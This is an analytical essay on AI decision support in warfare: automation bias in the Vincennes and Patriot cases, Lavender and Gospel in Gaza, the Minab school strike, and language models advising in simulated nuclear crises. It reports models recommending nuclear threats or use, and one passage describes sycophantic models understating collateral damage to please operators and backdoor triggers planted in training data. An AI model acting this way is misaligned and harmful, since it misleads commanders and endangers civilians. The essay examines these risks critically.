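People can lose skills they don't use. A 2003 Army briefing on the Patriot air-defense system, quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), reported that officers had trained for 12 years mainly against ballistic missiles and that some of the skills needed to keep track of other aircraft "have atrophied." Narrow training caused that loss, but automation can have the same effect. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita describe a similar worry about airline pilots, who get little practice flying by hand in difficult conditions because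 automation rarely requires it. An analyst who spends years confirming machine detections may lose the ability to read an image without them.

An order can take away an operator's authority to refuse an algorithm's recommendation. The cadet study by Kahn and colleagues raises the possibility that standard procedures will require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. An operator who obeys such a procedure is not biased, and a course on automation bias would not help, because the senior officers who wrote the procedure made the real decision.

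An analyst may also have the right to reject a target and still expect to suffer for doing so. If a rejected target later fires on friendly troops, everyone will know who rejected it, whereas an analyst who approved a false target can blame the software. Research on blame gives some reason to doubt that rejecting is the riskier choice for the analyst, since people tend to judge harmful inaction less harshly than harmful action, but a unit that rewards speed could easily reverse that tendency.

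### The Vincennes

Two air defense cases show how these conditions fail together. The systems predate modern machine learning, and their crews had far less time than most targeting staffs do. The cases are still useful because official inquiries examined what the people did.

On July 3, 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft by radar and displays the data to the crew. Later accounts of what went wrong contradict each other. According to an article from the Stanley Center, a US policy organization, Aegis misidentified the airliner as a fighter and the crew trusted the system too much. The cadet study and *AI Safety and Automation Bias* both state that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew disregarded this.

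The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) supports neither account. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type, and that people had to make that judgment. An operator identified the aircraft as an F-14 fighter after picking up a military transponder code. The code may have come from another aircraft at the airport, because the operator's equipment did not follow a moving target unless someone adjusted it by hand.

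Most of the team then believed the aircraft was a fighter. One officer called out that it might be a commercial flight, and the captain acknowledged this by raising a hand. Aegis recorded the airliner climbing past 12,000 feet, but a crew member kept reporting that it was descending. The captain's adviser on air threats passed on these reports without checking the console in front of him, which would have shown the aircraft climbing. The investigators called in medical experts, who suggested "scenario fulfillment," in which people who expect an attack reject information that does not fit. The captain had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire, all while fighting a gun battle with Iranian boats.

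The inquiry, under Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found no negligent or culpable conduct by US personnel and held Iran partly responsible for letting an airliner fly so near the fighting. It attributed much of the error to stress and lack of time. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* quotes the inquiry's conclusion that "task fixation and unconscious distortion of data may have played a major role." Senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude reports mattered. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, thought the last report may have been pivotal, while Crowe doubted that it settled the decision.

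Fogarty also concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on the combat system's data alone, so the case is a poor example of automation bias. It is not quite algorithm aversion either, because the crew had independent information but no attention to spare for it, and did not consider the altitude reading and then reject it.

### The Patriot shootdowns

The Patriot shootdowns are a clearer example of excessive trust. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three crew members. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the equipment for recognizing friendly aircraft performed very poorly, that batteries received little information from other air-defense systems, and that the operating protocol was "largely automatic," with crews trained to trust the software.

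That protocol suited a heavy missile attack, but in the Iraq war Patriot batteries engaged nine enemy missiles while the coalition flew some 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each missile. With so many friendly flights, even a tiny rate of false identification would produce some deaths. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put friendly fire at 18 percent of Patriot engagements in the war.

Patriot is an autonomous weapon in automatic mode, but *AI Safety and Automation Bias* reports that in some of the incidents it was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the attack on a misidentified aircraft. Hawley (2017), an Army engineering psychologist who worked with the system for more than 35 years, argues in *Patriot Wars* that the Army met its requirement for "positive human control" with little more than someone sitting at the console. Crews had learned rote drills and followed them. Hawley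 had warned of such accidents in an unpublished paper in 1992.

In *Machine Failing*, Ding (2024) puts more of the blame on procurement. Ding argues that a disconnect between the Army's users and its software contractors caused the Patriot malfunction, and that a better organizational culture in the Army could not have prevented it. The two explanations are compatible, because Hawley also criticizes a development process that gave crews few chances to influence an automatic engagement. But they suggest different remedies. A force can retrain its crews after it buys a system, but by then it may have little power to change what the system lets them see and do.

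### How long each target gets

The speed of AI targeting, which critics often cite, does not by itself show how carefully people checked the targets. US Central Command's roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign average one every 86 seconds. If a single team had reviewed them one after another, it would barely have had time to open the sources for each. Twenty teams working in parallel would have had about 29 minutes per target, enough to go back to the imagery and argue about it.

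The time available for each target is the number of teams multiplied by the hours they work, divided by the number of targets. Keeping twenty teams at work around the clock on 12-hour shifts takes forty teams. Extra teams add no time at a stage handled by one person. If a single commander must sign for every target, that commander has 86 seconds for each one, however long the analysts had. The commander can reasonably rely on the analysts, but then the analysts are making the judgment, and they need the time, the information and the freedom to refuse. Planners may have vetted many of the targets before the war began, in which case the first day's total is weak evidence of how long review took.

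More useful evidence would be how many people reviewed the nominations, how many minutes they spent and what share they rejected. The rejection rate is ambiguous, since a low one could result from good nominations or from inattentive reviewers. A force could tell the difference by adding known false targets to the queue during exercises and counting how many the reviewers approve. Even without such figures, there is good support for the premise that approval does not by itself amount to judgment. But the stronger claim that people usually approve targets without judging them remains unproven, and the case for global priority needs at least some version of that claim.

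### Whether judgment can be restored

Supporters of decision support reply that armies can protect judgment with training, better interfaces and compulsory second opinions. The cadets' results are encouraging, but Kahn and colleagues compared two groups rather than testing a training course. Hawley reports that after 2003 the Army taught Patriot crews that the system can be wrong, rehearsed incidents like the shootdowns, and showed trainees how to question an identification. But it did not lengthen the training much, and it still moved people to other jobs before they became proficient. In later tests of software upgrades, crews still made similar errors, especially when events departed from the script. Hawley doubts that anyone can reliably supervise a complex automated system at the speed Patriot requires. A targeting team with half an hour per target has an easier task, so his doubts may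 not apply there.

Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that the main danger lies in how people use AI rather than in the technology itself. Americans for Responsible Innovation holds that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a force has fielded a system. The *Vincennes* case supports this emphasis on design. The large screens the captain relied on could not show altitude in real time, and Crowe recommended adding an indicator of whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The Pentagon promised to modify the displays and give Aegis operators psychological tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

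A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that the most effective designs for reducing misplaced trust make users engage critically with the output and verify it. Explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust. Extra warnings may do little. Tesla recalled two million cars in December 2023 to add alerts and checks to its driver-assistance software, but the US road-safety regulator opened a new investigation the following April.

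A more promising design would make analysts record their own assessment before they see the software's recommendation. The airplane experiments worked this way, and the cadets still followed wrong AI advice in about one trial in twelve. Because no comparison group saw the advice first, the experiments can't show how much the procedure helped. The procedure would also lose some of the speed that armies buy the software for.

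None of these experiments tested a compulsory second opinion, and the record from real operations is discouraging. The *Vincennes* sought its superiors' agreement before it fired. The task force commander agreed based on the ship's report, which he had no time to verify. The captain of the USS *Sides*, which was also tracking the aircraft, judged that it posed no threat, and some of his crew thought it was an Iranian civilian flight. That independent and correct opinion apparently never reached the captain of the *Vincennes*.

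After the Tornado was lost in 2003, Patriot commanders put their launchers on standby so that someone would check again before any missile was fired. The system then reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, an error later traced to radar interference. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready status, intending only to prepare. The batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired and hit the F-18. The extra check failed in the Gulf because the second commander had only the first commander's information, and in Iraq because the officer did not realize that the order would launch a missile.

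## Errors in targeting and harm to civilians

The argument for global priority rests partly on the premise that errors in decision-support systems can harm civilians on a large scale. Testing that premise requires finding out how the errors arise, how common they are, and how much of the harm comes from choices commanders make knowingly. For example, a mistake can enter a database years before anyone nominates the target, and reviewers without independent information can easily miss it.

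### How an error gets onto a target list

Some errors come from outdated records. In May 2024 Human Rights Watch (2024) found data in the source code of the Israeli military's evacuation website, apparently posted by mistake. The data divided Gaza into 620 blocks and gave each a population consistent with a ten-year-old census. Human Rights Watch could not confirm how the military used the figures, though the data resembled press descriptions of its tools for tracking evacuation and planning operations. Israel had ordered more than a million people to evacuate, and a collateral-damage estimate based on such figures would be wrong wherever people had moved.

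Other errors come from a bad proxy. Software can only infer that someone belongs to an armed group, using signs that tend to accompany membership. Lavender, an Israeli system, scores people in Gaza on how likely they are to be militants. According to a *Washington Post* investigation that the NZ Herald reprinted, being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, or often changing address and phone number, could raise a person's score. Civilians under bombardment lose their homes and phones and change both, so a habit that might be suspicious in peacetime becomes a worse proxy just when the army relies on it most.

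People also choose bad proxies when they select targets. A former Israeli intelligence soldier told *Haaretz* that reservists with no intelligence background marked as a target anyone who displayed Hamas symbols on Facebook, according to Common Dreams' *IDF Vets*.

A system can also misinterpret sound evidence. Hamas operatives often used the Arabic word for watermelon as code for a bomb, and Israeli software could not distinguish those conversations from ones about fruit. An internal audit found that some of the Arabic-language tools failed to recognize key slang.

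An enemy may cause errors deliberately. Rosen and Anderson-Samways list spoofed sensor data, corrupted training data, and hidden triggers that make a model fail in use after it has behaved normally in testing. Cruder tricks might also work. Israel trained an image-recognition algorithm to find a type of fabric that Hamas used to conceal digging for buried rockets. Once Hamas knew this, it could have laid the same fabric over an empty field to draw an Israeli strike.

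Finally, a language model may give its operators the answers they want, a tendency called sycophancy. Rosen and Anderson-Samways give the example of a model that understates collateral damage because an accurate estimate would complicate the mission. Researchers have seen sycophancy in experiments, but there is no public evidence of it in a targeting cell. A force could easily test for it by requesting the same estimate twice, once in neutral words and once in words that reveal the commander's wish to strike, and comparing the numbers.

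### Why an accurate system can produce a bad list

Suppose an army screens 1,000,000 people, of whom 10,000 are fighters. Its system flags 90 percent of the fighters and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. The resulting list contains 9,000 fighters and 9,900 civilians, even though the system classified almost 99 percent of the population correctly. Civilians outnumber fighters 99 to 1 in the population, so even a 1 percent error rate puts more civilians than fighters on the list.

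The general formula for the share of flagged people who are fighters is

p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the fighters' share of the population, s is the share of fighters that the system flags, and f is the share of civilians that it wrongly flags. With p at 1 percent, f matters far more than s. If the system found every fighter but f stayed at 1 percent, the list would still be almost half civilian. If f fell to 0.1 percent, the system would flag only 990 civilians, and about 90 percent of the list would be fighters.

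The list also becomes less accurate as a war goes on. If half the fighters die or flee, the same system flags 4,500 fighters and still about 9,900 civilians, so more than two-thirds of the people on the list are civilians. Although the software has not changed, a test from the first week would now understate that share.

A human check can correct the list if it uses evidence that the system did not. An analyst who removed 90 percent of the civilians and kept 90 percent of the fighters would leave 8,100 fighters and 990 civilians. But in the *Post*'s investigation, one person said that at certain times the only corroboration required in Gaza was that the target was male. Even if half of the wrongly flagged civilians were women and girls, that check would leave 4,950 civilians on the list with the 9,000 fighters. A system that had learned from known militants would probably flag few women,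 so the check would remove even fewer civilians.

The false-positive rate of a system like Lavender is hard to measure. Human Rights Watch describes a February 2023 presentation in which the head of data science at Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence division, explained a tool that the organization believes was either Lavender or closely related to it. Developers train such a tool on data about people whom the military already suspects and about a much larger, unlabeled population. They can count how many of the known suspects the tool finds, but they cannot directly count how many civilians it flags because nobody has confirmed who the civilians are.

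Commanders also influence the error rate. Officers reportedly set the minimum score at which a person can become a target. If they lower it to get more targets, the people they add will look less like known militants, and a larger share of them will be civilians.

### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

Both sides agree that Israel has used these tools. Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) suggests buildings and other fixed sites as targets, while Lavender suggests people, according to a summary of the reporting by IEMed (2025), a Barcelona-based institute on the Mediterranean. In November 2023 the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) announced that Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts used to produce 50 new targets in Gaza a year and that the machine produced 100 a day.

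The most serious allegations appeared in *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation by the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* and its Hebrew partner Local Call. Six Israeli intelligence officers said that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that early in the war officers could adopt its lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that it was a man. They said the army often bombed the men at home at night with their families because they were easier to find there. A tracking tool called "Where's Daddy?" showed when the men had arrived.

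The officers also said that the army knew Lavender was wrong in about 10 percent of cases, or about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the list. The false-positive rate in the example above is instead the share of civilians wrongly flagged. Gaza had roughly two million inhabitants, so 3,700 wrong entries would put that rate below 0.2 percent. Lavender would then be a good classifier by the standards of the example, but it would still have put thousands of people in danger. The true figure could be higher, depending on how the army defined an error.

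The *Post*'s sources, more than a dozen people, support only parts of this account. Two said the army had required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction and cut this to one at the start of the war. A soldier said some poorly trained troops attacked people without any corroboration. But the *Post* also reported that vetting a recommendation took anywhere from three minutes to five hours, so twenty seconds may have been typical only of one officer or one kind of target.

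Some bad estimates did not come from AI. For a bombing campaign against about 50 buildings in northern Gaza, the soldier's unit had to estimate how many civilians were present. Its analysts counted the phones connected to a nearby tower and divided that count by the number of people thought to live in the district. If the result was 25 percent or less, the software showed a green light, and a commander could consider the strike. If half the residents were children without phones and half the adults' phones had dead batteries, the formula would return 25 percent even with everyone at home. It also averaged over a district, so one full building among many empty ones could get a green light.

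In an online statement last updated on October 19, 2026, the IDF (2024) rejects the allegations. It describes Lavender as a database that cross-references existing intelligence, and maintains that being listed there is not enough to make someone a target. According to the IDF, an analyst must examine each suggestion independently, an authorized intelligence officer must approve the target, and an operational commander must assess the expected civilian harm before deciding on the strike.

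One earlier denial is hard to accept. Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza* reports that in April 2024 the military said it did not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives. But a year earlier, the Unit 8200 officer had told an audience about a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists," first used in Gaza in 2021. Both statements could be true if the army had since retired the tool or considered finding people different from identifying them, but nothing in the denial suggests either.

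The rest of the dispute may be narrower than it looks. The IDF mostly describes what its procedures require, while the officers describe what they and their colleagues did in the first weeks of the war. These accounts could both be accurate, since a force can have sound procedures and not follow them. Review logs from those weeks would do more to show whether officers followed the procedures than another statement from either side.

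The argument resumed in September 2026 with *NAZA*, a documentary that Abraham directed with Rachel Szor. The title is the army's acronym for collateral damage. The film includes anonymous testimony from 24 military and intelligence personnel, according to David Israel's *Israeli military rejects documentary’s claims of deliberate civilian targeting* (2026). The IDF spokesperson objected that nobody can verify who the witnesses are. The *Guardian*, which produced the film, maintains that the testimony is genuine, according to Jewish News' *IDF accuses ‘NAZA’ Gaza documentary of ‘distorting facts’ over civilian deaths*. The witnesses' anonymity is weak evidence for or against their testimony, because describing military technology without approval is a crime in Israel. The film is also not fully independent of the 2024 investigation, since Abraham worked on both.

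The military's better objection is that these witnesses saw only the beginning of the process. An Israeli military source in JNS's *‘No strike was ever decided based on an algorithm’* lists five stages: intelligence, planning, legal review, a commander's authorization, and reassessment as new information arrives. An analyst who worked only on intelligence cannot know what precautions a commander later ordered, which is a good reason to discount what such witnesses say about final approvals. The objection is a weaker answer to the charge of misidentification, because planners and lawyers mostly learn who the target is from the intelligence file. Former officials told the *Post* that reports to senior commanders did not distinguish algorithmic findings from human ones, so later reviewers could not tell which files needed closer checking.

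Nobody has published a reliable count of the people who died because of a wrong entry. Gaza's Health Ministry had recorded more than 72,000 deaths by February 2026, but its figures do not separate civilians from combatants. TRT Haber's *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze'deki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale*, a Turkish summary, reports that *+972* alleges the army records everyone it kills after the system flags a target as a terrorist. If so, the army's data would conceal the system's false positives, and any later model trained on those data would repeat them. The IDF replies that it does assess the aftermath of strikes and has reviewed hundreds of incidents, Fabian reports in *‘Distorted, misleading, and disingenuous’*.

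### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the Iran war, US forces hit more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help, including the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Two Tomahawk missiles killed more than 150 people there, including at least 123 children, according to *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by the Los Angeles Times. O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) gives a toll of 156, including 120 children.

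The Bloomberg account relies on unnamed officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal investigation. The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound, and US intelligence still listed it as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 the school was walled off from the base and had separate entrances, and a 2018 image shows a soccer pitch and play markings. An American analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but logged them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The old classification went into Maven with the other candidate targets, and the school came out as a recommended target for the first day.

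Several later steps could have caught the mistake. The White House wanted an overwhelming opening attack, which left less time to finalize targets, and Maven cut work on the target lists from hours to minutes. Some staff at US Central Command expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. The officials did not know why they expected this. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

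Nobody from the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams reviewed the site either. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut those teams by about 90 percent, and Central Command's went from ten people to one. Their reviews were routine, though not mandatory. It is unclear whether a review would have raised doubts about the school, but the teams' job included mapping a target's civilian surroundings, and the soccer pitch was visible in satellite images.

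Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, has said that humans make the final decision on what to attack, and The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* points out that no reporting shows an AI system deciding to attack the school. This is correct, but it does not rule out that the software contributed. A person probably approved a false record partly because it had passed through a system they trusted to check it. This is automation bias, which can occur without any malfunction in the software.

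The Pentagon has not confirmed the account. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Hegseth's advisers told staff to expect no publication before the November 3 elections. The findings were still unpublished on November 26. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that in September UN investigators found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed a war crime at Minab and in a second strike at Lamerd that killed 22 people.

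One strike is not enough to estimate how often the system is wrong. If 99.9 percent of the entries on a list of 1,000 were correct, we would still expect one error, and O'Connor reports that 13,000 targets had been struck by the end of the first month. Minab may have been the only mistake of its kind, or there may have been others that killed fewer children and so did not attract an inquiry.

### Whether AI makes strikes more precise

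Supporters of decision support argue that it spares civilians, and Minab is a surprisingly good example for their case. The information that could have saved the school existed in 2019, but it was in the wrong system. Colonel Rotem Bashi, who commands an Israeli military software unit, says in Ynet's *Seconds that save lives* that everyone in the force now uses the same system with the same data. If Central Command had worked this way, the analyst's note might have reached the people choosing targets. After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target for reasons to disqualify the target. A person familiar with the work says the function has already caught some anomalies.

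There are other plausible reasons to expect AI to improve targeting. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the London defense institute RUSI, accepts that machine learning could in theory make analysts' decisions much more accurate by combining sources, though it found no sign that Israel corrected Lavender's model while using it. The IDF told the *Post* that its tools had "minimised collateral damage." Blaise Misztal of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America argues that finding enemy capabilities faster shortens a war and so reduces casualties.

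The evidence is thin, however. Neither the IDF's statement nor the report about Palantir's new function included figures. An internal Israeli audit, by contrast, found a language tool less accurate than a human officer. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the IDF who thinks Western armies must adopt AI, calls it a game-changer for pace but not for quality.

Advocates of precision usually have harm per strike in mind. Suppose a force makes 100 strikes that kill two civilians each, then adopts a system that halves the harm per strike and triples the number of strikes. Deaths rise from 200 to 300, although each strike is more precise. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, claims that something like this happened as Israeli bombs became more accurate, because precision became an argument for using more force. Harm per strike can also mislead because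 a force can lower the average without sparing anyone, for example by adding 200 strikes on empty warehouses.

A comparison with the same force, under the same rules, without the system would settle the claim. An army could do much of this in exercises. It could collect old cases in which the truth is now known, including several like Minab, and assign them at random to teams with and without the software. Each team would get the same deadline, and the army would count the civilian sites that each approved and the valid targets that each missed. Such a trial would measure accuracy but not the effect on tempo, because the number of cases would be fixed. To measure the effect on tempo, a force would need records of strikes and civilian deaths from commands that adopted the system at different times.

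Comparing wars is a poor way to measure how the software affects civilian deaths. By November 10, 2023, 35 days into the war, Israel had announced attacks on 15,000 targets in Gaza, more than twice the number in the whole 51-day war of 2014. But the attack Israel was responding to, its war aims and its rules for approving strikes had all changed since 2014, along with the technology. A comparison with the 11-day war of 2021 would be somewhat better, because Israel already used Gospel and similar tools then. A large increase in deaths per strike between 2021 and 2023 would therefore be hard to attribute to the mere presence of the software.

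### Faulty software, permissive rules and tempo

Critics often blame AI for harm that a perfect system would not have prevented. On October 31, 2023, Israel bombed several occupied buildings in the Jabalia refugee camp to kill a Hamas commander in a tunnel beneath them. Former intelligence personnel told *Haaretz* that the army expected about 100 people to be killed or wounded and that the chief of staff had to decide whether to approve the strike. One of them later put the deaths at around 250. Hamas reported 400 killed or wounded. The target was in fact a Hamas commander, so a more accurate classifier would not have removed him from the target list. A better casualty estimate might have prevented the strike, but only if the approving officer would have rejected one expected to kill 250 people.

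The rules on harm to civilians are as bitterly disputed as Lavender. Mimran told the *Post* that in 2014 the acceptable ratio was one civilian for each high-level terrorist. Breaking the Silence, an Israeli human-rights group that collects soldiers' testimony, put the ratio in the recent war at about 15 civilians for each low-level Hamas member. The IDF denies that its directives ever automatically authorized strikes that endangered a fixed number of civilians.

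A rough calculation with invented numbers shows why the rules matter so much. If 100 strikes target individuals, 10 of whom are civilians the system misidentified, and each strike also kills five bystanders, 510 civilians die. Perfect identification would cancel the ten mistaken strikes and leave 450 deaths, a reduction of 12 percent. Halving the number of strikes would leave 255. Limiting strikes to those that kill one bystander on average, with the same number of strikes and misidentifications, would leave 110. With similar numbers, improving the software's accuracy would prevent the fewest deaths of the three changes.

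The causes also reinforce each other. A permissive rule about junior militants does little damage when analysts can find only 50 new targets a year, but it becomes deadly when software produces 100 a day. The rush to use the list then gives people a reason to drop the second source. Ben Daniel, who describes the war as genocide, argues that Israel could not have killed on such a scale without AI. The best evidence for this is a reported exchange two days into the war, in which Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why the air force had struck 1,500 targets and not 5,000. The chief of staff answered that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets.

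But Netanyahu reportedly replied that he didn't care about targets and wanted buildings brought down. If the army would have obeyed him, it could have bombed much of Gaza without a target list, and AI mainly provided documentation for the strikes. If its officers would have insisted on an approved target for each bomb, the shortage of targets was a real limit on the bombing, and the software removed that limit. Much of the case against AI in Gaza depends on which of these is true, and the exchange does not settle it.

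The software played a small part in the error at Minab. It passed on a false record and had no function for checking it. The fast tempo removed the time in which someone might have checked a recent photograph, and cuts to the civilian-harm teams removed the people most likely to do so. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience such casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI that simply copies existing tasks can speed up such errors.

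The premise about civilian harm therefore needs rewording. There is good evidence that decision support can contribute to large-scale harm, mostly by supplying targets faster than people can check them and under rules that people wrote. There is much weaker evidence that software errors alone have caused harm on that scale. Lewis thinks the greatest risk is that nobody checks the results afterward. Lewis also thinks armies rarely get tools for preventing civilian harm because they rarely ask for them.

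## How decision support could escalate a crisis between states

The school in Minab was in a country that the United States was already bombing. If a similar error hit a state that was not yet at war, its government would have to decide, perhaps within hours, whether the attack was deliberate. One premise of the case for global priority is that decision support can speed up or worsen such a crisis. It might do so in at least five ways, each of which depends on conditions that are easy to overlook. Nearly all the evidence comes from simulations.

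### Five mechanisms and what each requires

Faster planning shortens a crisis only if leaders also act sooner. A government that gets its military options in ten minutes instead of six hours can use the time saved to think about them. It gives up that time only if its leaders expect the other side to move first, or think that by waiting they will lose something they cannot get back. Fear of a fast opponent can also make people rely on the software. In *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, Jacobs quotes Tong Zhao of Princeton University, who expects planners with extremely little time to have stronger incentives to rely on AI.

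A planning tool may also give tactical gains more weight than political consequences, because it scores options on what its designers can measure. Sinking a patrol boat might score well on expected losses and probability of success but still bring its country's allies into the conflict. Such advice escalates a crisis if the score omits the political consequences, nobody on the staff accounts for them, and the recommended action crosses a threshold that matters to the other government. None of the scores in the South Korean planning design described earlier measures how the enemy's leaders would react.

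When both sides in a crisis use AI decision support, each side's moves become data for the other's system. Whether the exchange escalates depends on how strongly each side responds. If every move is 10 percent stronger than the one it answers, the tenth reply is about 2.6 times as strong as the opening move, whereas if every move is 10 percent weaker, the tenth reply is about a third as strong. States have fallen into escalating exchanges without any software. AI makes them worse only if people approve its recommendations with little change, and if it either recommends stronger replies than people would have chosen or removes the pauses in which someone might have chosen a weaker one.

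A malfunction can look like an attack. From the ground, a drone that strays across a border because of a navigation fault looks the same as one sent deliberately. The fault escalates the crisis if the other side thinks the crossing was deliberate and responds, either before it hears an explanation or because it does not believe the one it hears. Disbelief would be reasonable, since a state caught probing a border would also call it an accident. Hotlines exist partly to address this problem. Its most serious form is a false alarm in a nuclear early warning system.

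Finally, leaders may trust a false assessment even though nothing has malfunctioned, for instance when a system mistakes a large exercise for preparation for an invasion. This requires that no independent source contradicts the assessment, or that people who doubt it cannot reach the leader. The cadets tested by Kahn and colleagues sometimes gave up a correct identification on an AI's advice, but they had seconds to decide and nobody to ask, whereas a head of government hears from several agencies. Hearing from several agencies offers less protection if they all use the same model, because their agreement would then be weak evidence that the model is right.

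### What models advise in a nuclear crisis

The largest test so far comes from CSIS and Scale AI, a company that sells AI tools for national security. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight language models to advise states on nuclear policy and collected about 380,000 answers. In half of the 151 scenarios, which concerned a crisis or conflict, the models chose between no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, and a threat or use of nuclear weapons. Each model answered every prompt five times, with the options in random order. No answer counted as correct, so the main score was the share of answers in which a model chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons.

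That share ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Almost all of it consisted of threats, and every model recommended actual nuclear use in less than 2 percent of its answers. Google's Gemini recommended it most often, at 1.9 percent, but also recommended no escalation most often, at 58 percent.

A staff officer should worry more about the models' inconsistency than about their averages. All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the crisis prompts. On 24 percent of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. DeepSeek did this on 42 percent. An officer who asked once would get a confident recommendation and would not know that asking again might reverse it. A force could easily require several runs and show the officer how the recommendations varied. But consistency doesn't make a model safe, since Gemini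 was also the most consistent model.

The models' answers depended heavily on which country they were advising. They chose a nuclear option in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues decline to call this bias, because real nuclear doctrines differ. The benchmark did not test forecasts, but if a model's forecasts followed the same pattern as its advice, an American officer who asked what North Korea would do next might expect a threat more often than the facts justified.

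In *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026), Scale AI warns against using the results to rank models by their suitability for nuclear decision support. The menu also lacked options a sensible adviser might suggest, such as consulting allies, sending a private signal or asking for more information. In a small check, Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to the crisis options, and the models chose it in 12 of 64 answers. Most of the alternatives the models proposed combined listed options or attached conditions to them.

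### Payne's simulated crises

In the experiment that drew the most headlines, models played the leaders themselves. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another and against copies of themselves in 21 games totaling 329 turns. In each game, two models led nuclear-armed states loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Both sides moved at the same time. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

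At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. Claude did so in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. No model chose any of the eight available concessions. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of 268 nuclear moves, which ranged from alerts upward.

The 95 percent figure is easy to misread because it is the share of games in which either side launched at least one nuclear strike, and an average game contained about 31 decisions. If each decision had an independent 10 percent chance of being a nuclear strike, 96 percent of games would include one. According to a critique on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, nuclear strikes made up no more than 11 percent of even the most aggressive model's actions. That rate is still alarming, given that no state has used a nuclear weapon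 in war since 1945, but it does not mean that the models nearly always chose to strike. The press release from King's College London, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), uses the figure for threats, because both sides also made nuclear threats in 95 percent of games.

The rules also encouraged escalation. In each turn, the side that had escalated more gained territory, and a large enough lead ended the game. A model that made a concession would normally have lost territory, which partly explains why no model made one.

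In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 escalated much further when a scenario had a deadline. Its typical peak rose from 175 to 900 on a scale where 450 marks tactical nuclear use and 1,000 all-out nuclear war, and it went from losing every game to winning three-quarters of them. The deadline made a loss at that point final but left the models as much opportunity to reason as before, so the result is not quite evidence about short decision times. It suggests that a model's advice may become more extreme when its side is about to lose, which is when a leader might most want calm advice. Payne acknowledges that the deadline games also used different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

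The games between copies of one model show that two AI systems do not always drive each other to escalate. Claude against Claude ended in a knockout on turn 7. GPT-5.2 against itself lasted the full 40 turns, and neither side went beyond nuclear signaling. Each model played itself only once, so these games are only illustrations, but they suggest that the risk of escalation depends on which systems face each other.

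Payne also simulated accidents. When a model made a nuclear-level move, the program had a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps more severe. The side that moved was told it was an accident, while its opponent saw only the action. Accidents occurred in 86 percent of games. They caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars, after GPT-5.2 had chosen a less severe move. The program made these changes, so Jacobs is wrong to describe the accidents as cases in which the models exceeded their own reasoning.

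The LessWrong critique rightly objects that the accidents could only escalate the crisis, and that the two worst ones ended the game before anyone could explain. The accidents illustrate how a malfunction can cause a disaster that neither side chose, but Payne set their frequency, so the games don't show how often this would happen in practice.

### Whether the game or the model causes the escalation

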